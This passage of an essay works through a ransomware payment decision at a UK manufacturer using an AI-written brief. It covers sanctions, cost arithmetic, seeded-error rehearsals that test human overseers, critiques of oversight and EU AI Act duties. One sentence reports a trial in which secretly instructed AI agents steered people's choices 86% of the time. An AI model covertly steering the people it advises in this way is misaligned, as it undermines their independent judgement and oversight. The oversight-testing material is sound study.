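*In a ransomware crisis, 'should we pay?' is the wrong first question* (Wong, 2026) also puts payment at the end of a longer chain of decisions. Wong works for Howden, an insurance broker that helps companies prepare for attacks. The order isn't rigid, since other work can go on during a sanctions check, which can take hours. But some steps lose most of their value if they come late. For example, an executive who has already read the brief can't write down what she thought before reading it.

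### The first call

The company is not a public body and doesn't run critical infrastructure, so the payment ban that the Cabinet Office announced in December 2026 wouldn't apply to it, even once the ban becomes law. The company is still subject to sanctions law. OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024) puts the maximum civil penalty at £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. A £1.5 million ransom could therefore bring a penalty of up to £1 million on top, and a breach can also lead to prison. OFSI is unlikely to license a ransom payment, so a sanctions match effectively rules out paying.

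The company's lawyer searches for the gang's name and bitcoin address. Since 28 January 2026, the UK Sanctions List has been the only source for British designations, according to OFSI. The 2024 text also directed readers to a second list, which has since closed, so a model working from an old copy could report a search of the wrong list. A search that finds no match isn't conclusive, because the prohibition extends to entities that a sanctioned person owns or controls, and their names may not appear on the list. The company has a sales office in the US, so the lawyer has to check the American rules too.

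A company that leaves this step until last may spend two days weighing an option it can't lawfully use. Under pressure from the deadline, it may also pay before the lawyer has finished.

The incident lead reports the attack to the authorities the same morning. If a victim reports early and promptly discloses any payment to a sanctioned person, OFSI generally treats this as a mitigating factor. OFSI also says the National Crime Agency is very unlikely to investigate a victim who has cooperated in this way. The NCSC says that involving it may also reduce any fine from the ICO, the data protection regulator.

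The police may even have a decryption key. After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, it offered hundreds of victims a decryption tool that saved them about $99 million in ransoms. That figure comes from the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026). In the worked case, the police have no key for the gang's software.

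Next, the company needs to know who decides. In Clifford Chance's *Cyber survival strategies for boards* (2026), the lawyer Samantha Ward recalls a client that faced a large ransom demand. The client assembled a team of specialists, but "nobody knew where the buck stopped" or who could authorise the payment. A company in that position has to design its approval process while losing money every hour.

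In March, the valve maker's board authorised the chief executive to approve a payment of up to £2 million after consulting the chair. The operations director takes over if the chief executive is unreachable or too tired to continue. The finance director, who would release the money, has no say in whether to pay.

### A first view on paper

At 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday, before opening the brief, the chief executive writes this note:

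> My first view is that we should refuse to pay. I would pay only for the decryptor, and only if paying is likely to save us at least £1 million or somebody's health depends on it. I give no weight to a promise to delete data.

The criteria matter more than the first view, because people tend to adjust their criteria to suit the option they already like. *Constructed Criteria* found this in three studies of hiring. Participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs stereotyped as male or female. They redefined what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

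Hiring decisions are very different from ransom decisions, but an executive can also change her criteria to fit the choice she prefers. If she wants to pay and the brief estimates that paying would save £600,000, she can easily decide that £600,000 was always enough. If she has already written down £1 million as the minimum saving, she can still change her mind, but she will have to explain why.

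The first view is also worth keeping, partly because it may change. Jonathan Kewley, another partner at Clifford Chance, estimates that around 80% of the firm's clients say they would pay a ransom. Far fewer victims pay in the cases that insurers and consultancies handle. The groups are different, so the gap doesn't prove that executives change their minds, but what people expect to do before an attack is probably a poor guide to what they will do once they know the facts.

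### Reading the brief

Clifford Chance's lawyers often see the IT, legal and communications teams working from different versions of events. They recommend a single document that contains only verified facts and that someone updates as the facts change. The valve maker's incident lead keeps such a document on a laptop that was never connected to the company's network, and the model uses it as the main source for the brief. Half a page of the brief looks like this:

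| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and true deadline | Whether to pay £1.5m in bitcoin. Attackers' deadline: Thursday, 6 p.m. Last time to approve a payment: Thursday, noon, because buying the bitcoin takes six hours |
| Established facts | The production-planning system is encrypted (incident lead, Tuesday, 5:05 a.m.). The attackers unlocked three sample files (negotiator, Tuesday, 1:30 p.m.) |
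| Inferences | The backups are clean: 70% (backup engineer). Confidence is low, because the estimate rests on logs. The decryptor would work: 65% (negotiator) |
| Time and cost | Restoring takes 9 days from clean backups and 21 days otherwise (backup engineer). A working decryptor takes 6 days, and a failed one wastes 2 (negotiator). Each day of downtime costs £0.4m (finance director) |
| Unknowns | Whether the backups are clean: a test takes 12 hours, and nobody has started one. What the attackers took: investigators have searched half the file servers |
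| Legal bars | No match for the gang's name or bitcoin address on the UK or US lists (law firm, Tuesday, 3 p.m.). Advice on the remaining risk: due Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| Options | Refuse, pay for the decryptor, offer less, ask for more time, or test the backups first |

The sample files came from a negotiator's first exchange with the gang. Wong points out that specialists can use this kind of contact to verify claims and gather information without signalling that the company intends to pay.

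An executive who skips the brief and relies on phone calls will probably give too much weight to whoever called last. She would also have to do the following arithmetic in her head.

### What the figures add up to

Let q be the chance that the backups are clean. If the company refuses to pay, it loses £0.4 million a day for either 9 or 21 days. In millions of pounds, the expected cost is:

*Refusing* = 0.4 × [9q + 21(1 − q)] = 8.4 − 4.8q

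If it pays, it loses the ransom. There is a 65% chance that it then also loses six days of production. There is a 35% chance that the decryptor fails, in which case the company loses two days and falls back on its backups:

*Paying* = 1.5 + 0.65 × (0.4 × 6) + 0.35 × (0.4 × 2 + 8.4 − 4.8q) = 6.28 − 1.68q

The two costs are equal when q is about 0.68.

| Chance that the backups are clean | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Cheaper choice |
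|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £8.40m | £6.28m | Pay |
| 0.3 | £6.96m | £5.78m | Pay |
| 0.68 | £5.14m | £5.14m | Neither |
| 0.7 | £5.04m | £5.10m | Refuse, just |
| 0.95 | £3.84m | £4.68m | Refuse |
| 1 | £3.60m | £4.60m | Refuse |

Using the engineer's estimate of 70%, refusing is cheaper by about £64,000, which is less than the cost of four hours of downtime. Paying would become cheaper if the ransom were discounted by 5%, or if the decryptor's chance of working were 67% instead of 65%. Nobody knows either probability that precisely, so the chief executive has no good reason to prefer one option based on these figures.

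They are still worth working out. *Taming the Ransomware Threats* (2024) argues that attackers try to make payment look like a gain, and that companies under high risk give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. It recommends using a calculation to correct for these effects. But a calculation can't correct a bad estimate of q, and it can make a bad estimate look more reliable than it is.

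### Hearing the other side

The chief executive's first view is to refuse, so she asks the sales director to argue for paying. She chooses him because he actually thinks the company should pay. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which somebody played the part. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than those using any of the three versions of the role tested. An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

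A company can't always find a sincere dissenter at short notice, but an assigned one is probably better than none. In an experiment reported in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that relied on expert advice. The two results are compatible because the experiment didn't compare a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter.

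A model can also play devil's advocate. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested one in group decisions. A junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The effect on the decisions was subtle, and another junior doubted that it was worth the effort. At the valve maker, the model takes a few minutes to list the weaknesses in the cases for both refusing and paying. The sales director then speaks for fifteen minutes.

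He tells the chief executive that one customer, which makes dialysis machines, has only 12 days' stock of the company's valves. The brief left this out because the model had read the incident reports, but nobody had given it the sales spreadsheet that contained this fact. Under the Counter Ransomware Initiative's guidance, victims should assess the impact on customers, including indirect effects through the supply chain, so the brief should have had an entry for it. Without the sales director, the company might not have noticed the gap until the customer rang.

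Hearing both sides doesn't usually change many minds. *To Pay or Not to Pay* (Treadwell, 2025) describes a conference debate in which hundreds of IT professionals voted on four invented ransom cases before and after the arguments. The biggest shift was over a small town that had lost its water treatment systems and faced a $50,000 demand. At first 58% favoured paying, and 14% moved to refusing after the debate. If that means 14% of the whole audience, most of the audience then favoured refusing. In each of the other cases, 8% or fewer changed their minds.

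Voting in a conference hall is also much easier than deciding for one's own company. But small shifts matter when opinion is close, and the first vote on a hospital's case was 145 to 135 in favour of paying.

### The backup test

A restore test would take 12 hours and cost £0.2 million in extra downtime. The chief executive can decide whether the test is worth that by comparing what the company would do with and without the result.

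If the test shows that the backups are clean, refusing costs £3.6 million and paying costs £4.6 million, so the company would refuse. If they aren't clean, refusing costs £8.4 million and paying £6.28 million, so on cost alone it would pay. At the engineer's 70%, the expected cost in millions of pounds is:

*Deciding after the test* = 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 6.28 = 4.40

Without the test, the cheaper choice costs £5.04 million, so the information is worth £0.64 million. After the cost of the delay, waiting for this one fact leaves the company £0.44 million better off on average. The company should therefore run the test before it decides.

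Knowing for certain whether the decryptor works would be worth slightly more, about £0.74 million. But the company can't find that out without paying. Unlocking three sample files shows that the gang has a key, but not that its software will work on a whole network.

The test is worth £0.64 million only if it is conclusive. The Counter Ransomware Initiative warns that attackers may have compromised the backups as well, so opening a few restored files isn't enough. The engineers restore several servers on an isolated network and search them for the intruders' tools. A test that missed a fifth of bad backups would still be worth about £0.51 million. Testing also helps legally, because OFSI counts an attempt to restore from backups as part of the diligence it expects before a payment.

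#### One wrong entry

Suppose the model had read a log showing that every backup job finished and had written "95%" in the brief, but had missed a report that the intruders had controlled the backup server for three weeks. Suppose the evidence supports 30%. Refusing looks cheaper by £0.84 million at 95%, but paying is cheaper by £1.18 million at 30%. This one error would change which option looks cheaper, even if everything else in the brief were correct.

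The error would also discourage the company from checking. At 95%, the test seems to be worth only £0.11 million, because it would change the decision one time in twenty. The test costs £0.2 million, so a board that believed the brief could reasonably decide not to run it. At 30%, the test is worth £0.3 million and the company should run it.

A company therefore can't rely on the calculation to show which entries need checking, because the calculation depends on those entries. Before using the figure for the backups, someone should ask the engineer what it is based on.

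### What the sum leaves out

The backups fail the test. By 7 a.m. on Wednesday, the engineers have found the attackers' remote-access program on the restored servers. The chance that the backups are clean is now zero, so refusing costs £8.4 million and paying costs £6.28 million on average.

That average combines two very different outcomes. If the decryptor works, paying costs £3.9 million in total. If it fails, the company loses £10.7 million, £2.3 million more than if it had refused. A company that could survive a loss of £9 million but not £11 million might refuse for that reason alone.

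The calculation also leaves out several harms that have no agreed price.

**Stolen data.** The Counter Ransomware Initiative advises victims to leave out of the payment decision any costs they would face whether or not they pay, such as notifying people and any penalty for failing to protect their data. The NCSC adds that the ICO doesn't treat paying criminals as reducing the risk and wouldn't lower a penalty because a victim paid. The decision then depends on how much harm publication would do and how much a payment would reduce the chance of it.

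The NCSC also tells victims to consider risks to life and to vulnerable people. The valve maker's payroll files contain home addresses, and one employee has moved to escape a violent former partner. The company should warn that employee at once, whether or not it pays.

**Funding crime.** The calculation includes the £1.5 million ransom only as a loss to the company. It leaves out the next victim's losses if the gang spends the money on another attack.

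The risk of repeat extortion adds roughly £0.33 million to the expected cost of paying, if the valve maker faces the 22% chance of a further demand that the Proofpoint survey suggests and would pay another £1.5 million. At the original estimate of 70%, that addition would have made refusing clearly cheaper. After the failed test, paying is still cheaper, by £1.79 million instead of £2.12 million.

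OFSI knows of victims who paid, recovered their files and were then attacked by another group through the same weakness. The NCSC therefore asks victims to find out how the attackers got in, and not to take the attackers' own explanation at face value.

**Staff and customers.** Three weeks without production would leave agency workers without pay. It would also leave the dialysis customer without valves for more than a week, and some patients might miss treatment. The NCSC asks victims how long they can sustain their workarounds. Here, staff could make about a quarter of the customer's valves by hand.

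A model could assign each of these harms a monetary value and add it to the total. But it would then be deciding how much strangers' losses count against the company's own, which nobody has authorised it to do. The calculation can show how much it costs to act on a principle. After the failed test, refusing to pay in order to avoid funding criminals costs an expected £2.12 million. Whether that is worth it depends on what the company owes to future victims, to its staff and to patients it will never meet.

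Directors must make that judgement because they will have to answer for it. Clyde & Co's *Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that legal, ethical, commercial and reputational considerations may conflict, and that regulators and courts often revisit the decision with full information. Clyde & Co is a law firm that sells crisis exercises to boards, but that doesn't undermine the point.

### The decision

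At 9:40 a.m. on Wednesday, after the lawyer has advised on the remaining sanctions risk, the chief executive decides to pay for the decryptor. The expected saving is above the £1 million she wrote down on Tuesday, and patients' health may depend on the outcome. The chair disagrees, because the money will fund more attacks.

Both positions are reasonable. A board that had set its threshold at £3 million, or had resolved never to pay, could refuse on the same facts, although it would then have to find the dialysis customer another supplier. The Counter Ransomware Initiative strongly discourages payment but accepts that some victims may consider it.

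It helps to set a time for the decision and to pose it as a yes-or-no question. Otherwise the company can drift into paying, for example because the negotiator has already agreed a price and nobody wants to go back on it. It can also drift into refusing by letting the deadline pass.

### Releasing the money

The chief executive can approve the payment but can't send it. The finance director makes four checks first:

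- He phones the chief executive on a number he already has, to confirm the amount.
- He compares the bitcoin address with the one in the original ransom note.
- He asks the lawyer to repeat the sanctions search.
- He confirms that the insurer has consented in writing.

A British case shows why the payment address matters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Security Pro Jailed for Attempted Extortion*, a company in Oxford received a ransom email after a breach in 2018. Ashley Liles, one of its IT security analysts, was helping to investigate. He opened senior board members' emails more than 300 times, changed the attacker's email address to an almost identical one and sent the company his own payment details. The company refused to pay, and a court later jailed Liles for three years and seven months. If the company had agreed to pay, the money would have gone to him unless somebody had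 compared the new details with the original message.

The phone call guards against impersonation, because a familiar face on a video call is not enough to confirm someone's identity. Clifford Chance cites the engineering group Arup, where fraudsters used a deepfake of a senior manager in 2024 to obtain a transfer of $25 million.

A second person can't prevent every betrayal. Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, while BlackCat paid him to reveal what those victims were prepared to offer. He also passed on their insurance limits, according to CyberScoop, and five victims paid a combined $75.3 million. The US Department of Justice announced in July 2026 that he had been sentenced to 70 months in prison.

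A finance director checking those payments would have found the right amount going to the right address. A company can better protect itself against a corrupt negotiator by telling him only the next offer, not the most it would pay or its insurance limit.

### The record

The NCSC advises victims to record their decisions offline or on systems the attack hasn't affected, and to note what data they are missing as well as what they have. The Counter Ransomware Initiative adds that the record should be auditable and explain each decision briefly.

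New York law has a more specific list. The New York State Senate's *Notice and explanation of ransom payment* (2025) sets out what local governments and public authorities must report within 30 days of paying. They must state why the payment was necessary, how much they paid and how, which alternatives they considered, and what they did to find alternatives and comply with sanctions. Jones Day's *NYDFS expands cybersecurity regulations* (2023) describes a similar duty for financial firms in the state. Neither rule applies to a British valve maker, but the list is a good starting point for any company that pays. Most of it is just as useful for a company that refuses, since shareholders may later ask why the plant stayed closed for three weeks.

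It omits a few things that matter when a model has written the brief, such as what the decision-maker thought before reading it and whether anyone found a mistake in it. The valve maker's record includes them:

> At 9:40 a.m. on Wednesday, under the board's authority of March, I decided to pay £1.5m in bitcoin for the decryptor. Before reading the brief, I wanted to refuse. I changed my mind because the backups failed the test and the dialysis customer has valves for only 12 days. The expected cost is £8.4m if we refuse and £6.28m if we pay, but paying would cost £10.7m if the decryptor fails. I considered four alternatives: refusing would take 21 days, the police have no free key, the attackers twice refused a lower price, and making valves by hand would supply only a quarter of what the customer needs. The payment funds criminals and may lead to a second demand, and the chair would have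 refused. I gave no weight to the promise to delete data. A sanctions check at 9:15 a.m. found no match, and the lawyer's advice is attached. An AI model wrote the brief, which omitted the dialysis customer, and criticised the cases for paying and refusing. It made no recommendation. A sanctions match, a free key or another supplier for the customer would have changed my decision. Signed, chief executive.

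According to Clyde & Co, disputes over directors' handling of an attack often depend on the quality and timing of the board's decisions and on the documented reasoning behind them. Without a record, a company has to reconstruct that reasoning from memory, and the experiments with pilots showed that people's memories of what they checked are unreliable. Clifford Chance also advises boards to consider which documents should be legally privileged, so the lawyer should see the record before it circulates.

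The chief executive signs before anyone runs the decryptor, because an account of her reasons written after it failed would probably be different. There is a 35% chance that the decryptor will fail and leave the company £2.3 million worse off than if it had refused to pay.

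## Rehearsing, measuring and assigning responsibility

The valve maker learned about its dialysis customer only because the sales director knew how many valves the customer had left. To find out before an attack how often its people would notice a gap like that, a company can rehearse with practice briefs that contain deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test for companies handing their research over to AI agents. The company would plant flawed proposals and measure what share of them the responsible people override. The idea has precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples.

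### A rehearsal with seeded errors

Suppose somebody outside the valve maker's incident team writes 20 two-page briefs about invented attacks. Ten are sound, and ten contain one serious error each. For each brief, the chief executive can open the source files and phone colleagues who play the engineer and the lawyer before she decides whether to pay. She isn't told how many briefs contain errors. At 20 minutes a brief, the set takes nearly seven hours, so the company would have to spread it over several sessions.

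| Seeded error | What the brief contains | What the source file contains | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about backups | "Engineers restored the planning system from backup on Friday" | A log of a completed backup, with no restore | She asks for the log or phones the engineer, and stops relying on the claim |
| Missing sanctions warning | "No match for the gang's name" | A lawyer's memo linking the bitcoin address to a sanctioned person | She asks about the address before she decides |
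| Slanted order of options | Paying first, refusing last | The same facts in no particular order | Her decision is the same when the order is reversed |

The first two errors should be serious enough to change the decision. The company can then compare her choices with those of someone who accepts every brief as written. If their choices always match, her judgement is adding nothing to the brief.

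The errors also have to be fair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability and on whether the available interventions work. Each false claim should be contradicted by a document, so that catching it doesn't depend on luck, but it shouldn't be so obvious that everybody looks vigilant. Mistakes the model made in earlier tests are a good source of realistic examples.

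The company should record the errors she catches, the sound statements she rejects, the time she takes, and whether reordering a brief changes her decision. A reader who rejects everything would catch every error, so the number of errors caught means little without the number of sound statements rejected. Time matters because catching an error after the true deadline is useless.

The order test needs separate groups, since a manager who reads the same case twice will remember her first answer. The company could give one version to ten managers and the reversed version to ten others. If seven of the first group and four of the second chose to pay, that would be only weak evidence that order matters, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 37% of the time if order had no effect.

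### What ten seeded errors can show

Suppose the chief executive catches eight of the ten errors. Her true catch rate could be well below 80%, because somebody who catches only half of all errors will sometimes catch eight out of ten by chance. The usual 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. It excludes rates so low that she would catch eight or more less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that she would catch eight or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

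What matters to the company is how many bad briefs get past her:

*Bad briefs that get through* = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the share of briefs with a serious error and c is the catch rate. If e is 10%, a catch rate of 80% lets through 2% of all briefs, and a catch rate of 44% lets through 5.6%. More errors narrow the range, but slowly:

| Errors caught | Catch rates compatible with the result | Bad briefs that get through, if 10% are bad |
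|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 0.3% to 5.6% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 0.6% to 4.4% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | 1.0% to 3.4% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 1.3% to 2.9% |

If she catches all ten errors, her true miss rate could still be as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). With a true miss rate of m, the chance of missing none of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 26%. She would have to catch 59 errors in a row to bring the bound down to 5%.

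Wrong rejections can cancel the benefit of the catches. Counting the two as equally harmful:

*Net gain from the reader* = e × c − (1 − e) × r

Here r is the share of sound briefs in which she rejects something true and decides worse as a result. With e at 10%, c at 80% and r at 5%, her judgement improves the outcome in 8% of cases and worsens it in 4.5%, a net gain of 3.5 percentage points. If her catch rate is really 44%, the gain disappears. If the model improves until only 1% of briefs are bad, her judgement does more harm than good unless r is below about 0.8%.

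This count is harsh, because most rejections should lead to a phone call, not a bad decision. But it suggests the company should train its executives to check doubtful claims before discarding them. The formula also covers only the facts in the decision, not the value judgements.

### Why ransom decisions are hard to measure

Airport screeners look at bags all day, so a fictitious weapon can appear in one without warning. Chief executives don't make ransom decisions regularly, so a test can't be hidden among real ones, and they know when they are in an exercise. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so exercise results plausibly overstate how much executives would catch in a real incident.

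A company could run the test under more ordinary conditions by planting an error in a routine security report that the same model writes each month. Someone would have to disclose the error before anyone acted on it. This would test how the decision-maker reads on an ordinary day, but not how she reads at four in the morning with the plant closed, and no rehearsal can ethically reproduce the fear of losing a company.

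Little evidence from elsewhere fills the gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. According to Pistillo and colleagues, even the leading AI companies, which test their automated monitors with planted failures, have not published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors.

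Pooling would help with the numbers. An insurer or a trade association could run the same ten seeded errors at ten companies. If the executives caught 80 of the 100, the table's last row would suggest a rate of 71% to 87%. That range is too narrow, because ten answers from one person aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. A standard correction is:

*Effective number of errors* = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

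Here n is the total number of errors, k is the number per person, and ρ measures how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ρ at 0.2, the 100 errors provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 64% to 90%.

A pool could also compare methods, for example by giving a sealed recommendation to only half the companies. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 65% would take about 135 independent errors in each half, far more than one company could test. But an average across companies is a poor guide to a particular chief executive, who may be much better or worse than the rest. Companies may also hesitate to take part if an insurer could use a poor score to raise their premiums, so the organiser would need to keep the results anonymous.

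### Oversight as a formality

Some critics think that putting a person in charge often protects the system more than the people it affects. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

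One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

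Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators had made it worse. But they had acted on wrong information, in a control room somebody else had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged pipes.

A chief executive who refuses to pay because the brief wrongly describes the backups as clean is in a similar position. But she has much more power than those operators, since she could have ordered a restore test or refused to buy the tool. The analyst who had ten minutes to initial the brief is more likely to be the crumple zone in a ransomware attack.

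Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and found two flaws in them. First, the policies ask people to do oversight that most research suggests they can't do reliably. Second, the policies make faulty tools look safe to adopt, and shift the blame for any harm from the leaders who chose the tools and the suppliers who built them to the staff who operate them.

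In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time but blamed sloppy investigative work. The suppliers also blamed the people using the system. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put the system into use.

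Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where staff use predictive tools on one case after another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them as the volume grows. A single ransom payment doesn't have that problem, but the person who approves it can still have little influence on the decision. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. To judge the agents' influence, one would also need to know how often people chose the same options when the agents had not been told to favour them.

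Green doesn't want to hand the decisions to machines. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. A private company has no close equivalent of public approval, but its board could demand the rehearsal results before approving a briefing tool.

### Checking the conditions one by one

The reply to these critics is that "a human is in charge" covers several conditions, and a company can check each one separately.

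| Condition | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | In a rehearsal, have a colleague without authority ask finance to release the money | Finance agrees |
| Time | Time how long it takes to read the brief and trace the claims that matter most | It takes longer than the true deadline allows |
| Information | Ask the decision-maker to find the restore log and reach the backup engineer | She can see only the brief |
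| Power to refuse | Have her reject the brief or the payment | The payment goes ahead, or colleagues treat her as an obstacle |

Information is probably the easiest of these to neglect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI system's outputs can't reliably catch its errors. That is especially true of the missing sanctions warning, which even a careful reader couldn't detect without access to the lawyer's memo.

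An analyst who initials briefs should pass the same checks. If he has only ten minutes and can't see the logs, the company should give him more time and access to the logs, or stop treating his initials as a safeguard.

These checks answer only part of Green's argument. American judges can overrule risk scores and often do so badly, for example by detaining people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The four conditions make it possible for a person to change the outcome, and the seeded errors test whether she does.

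### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's text, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

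Article 14 also requires awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that this duty falls on providers, the companies that supply the systems. Awareness is a weak safeguard, though, since training didn't protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial.

How to prove compliance is also unclear. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An assessor using a checklist might check whether the overseer has learned about over-reliance and has a stop button, but an executive could satisfy both items and then miss all ten seeded errors. An experiment would show whether she catches them, but experiments are expensive, their results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues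 suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

#### When it applies

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, states that systems already in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the Annex III duties unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

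#### Whether it covers a ransom briefing tool

Probably not. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and advice on paying a ransom is not a listed use. The nearest category is critical infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines, a system falls into it only if it meets three conditions:

- Its intended use is as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
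- That use concerns critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it has officially been designated a critical entity.

A tool that summarises an insurance policy and a ransom note does not meet the first condition. Recital 55 of the Act also excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

The answer could change if an electricity company used the same model to brief managers on whether to shut down part of the grid. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them, because that system only enriches the decision. The two are hard to tell apart, and a supplier could easily describe one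 product either way.

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A system that only briefs the person making the decision is therefore not exempt on that ground. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

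Companies that supply or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and this duty covers a ransom briefing tool whatever its class. Before the July amendment softened the duty, companies had to take measures to ensure literacy. For a company in the EU, a rehearsal with seeded errors would be a sensible way to meet the duty, and would teach the chief executive more than a slide about automation bias.

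### Who answers for a bad brief

There is little case law on AI-written briefs, so responsibility for errors in them has to be decided mostly under general legal rules. In the worked case, the wrong figure of 95% for the backups could have cost the company an expected £1.18 million. The executive, the security team and the supplier might each have to answer for part of that loss.

**The executive** is responsible for the decision. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who asked where the brief's 95% figure came from and got a plausible answer has a much better defence than one who didn't ask. In the US, Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A model probably doesn't count as any of these, so a named employee should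 read the brief and adopt it as their own. None of this is a defence to a sanctions violation, because liability is strict.

**The security team** should answer for the files it gives the model and the checks it agreed to make. The incident lead is at fault if he never supplied the report that intruders had controlled the backup server. If he supplied it and the model ignored it, he is at fault only if his checks should have caught that. When employees' carelessness at work harms outsiders, their employer normally pays, so an analyst is more likely to be fired than successfully sued. For the analyst who had ten minutes, being fired would still be the unfair outcome that Elish describes.

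**The supplier** is liable mainly under its contract. Software contracts commonly disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate and cap damages, often at about a year's fees. If the valve maker pays £40,000 a year for the tool, such a cap would cover around 3% of the £1.18 million. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it only lets individuals claim for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it doesn't cover a company's lost profits.

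A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap. A small one could more realistically ask the supplier to disclose the model's error rates on similar documents, give notice before changing the model, and keep a copy of everything that went into each brief. Without that copy, nobody could tell whether the report about the backup server reached the model.
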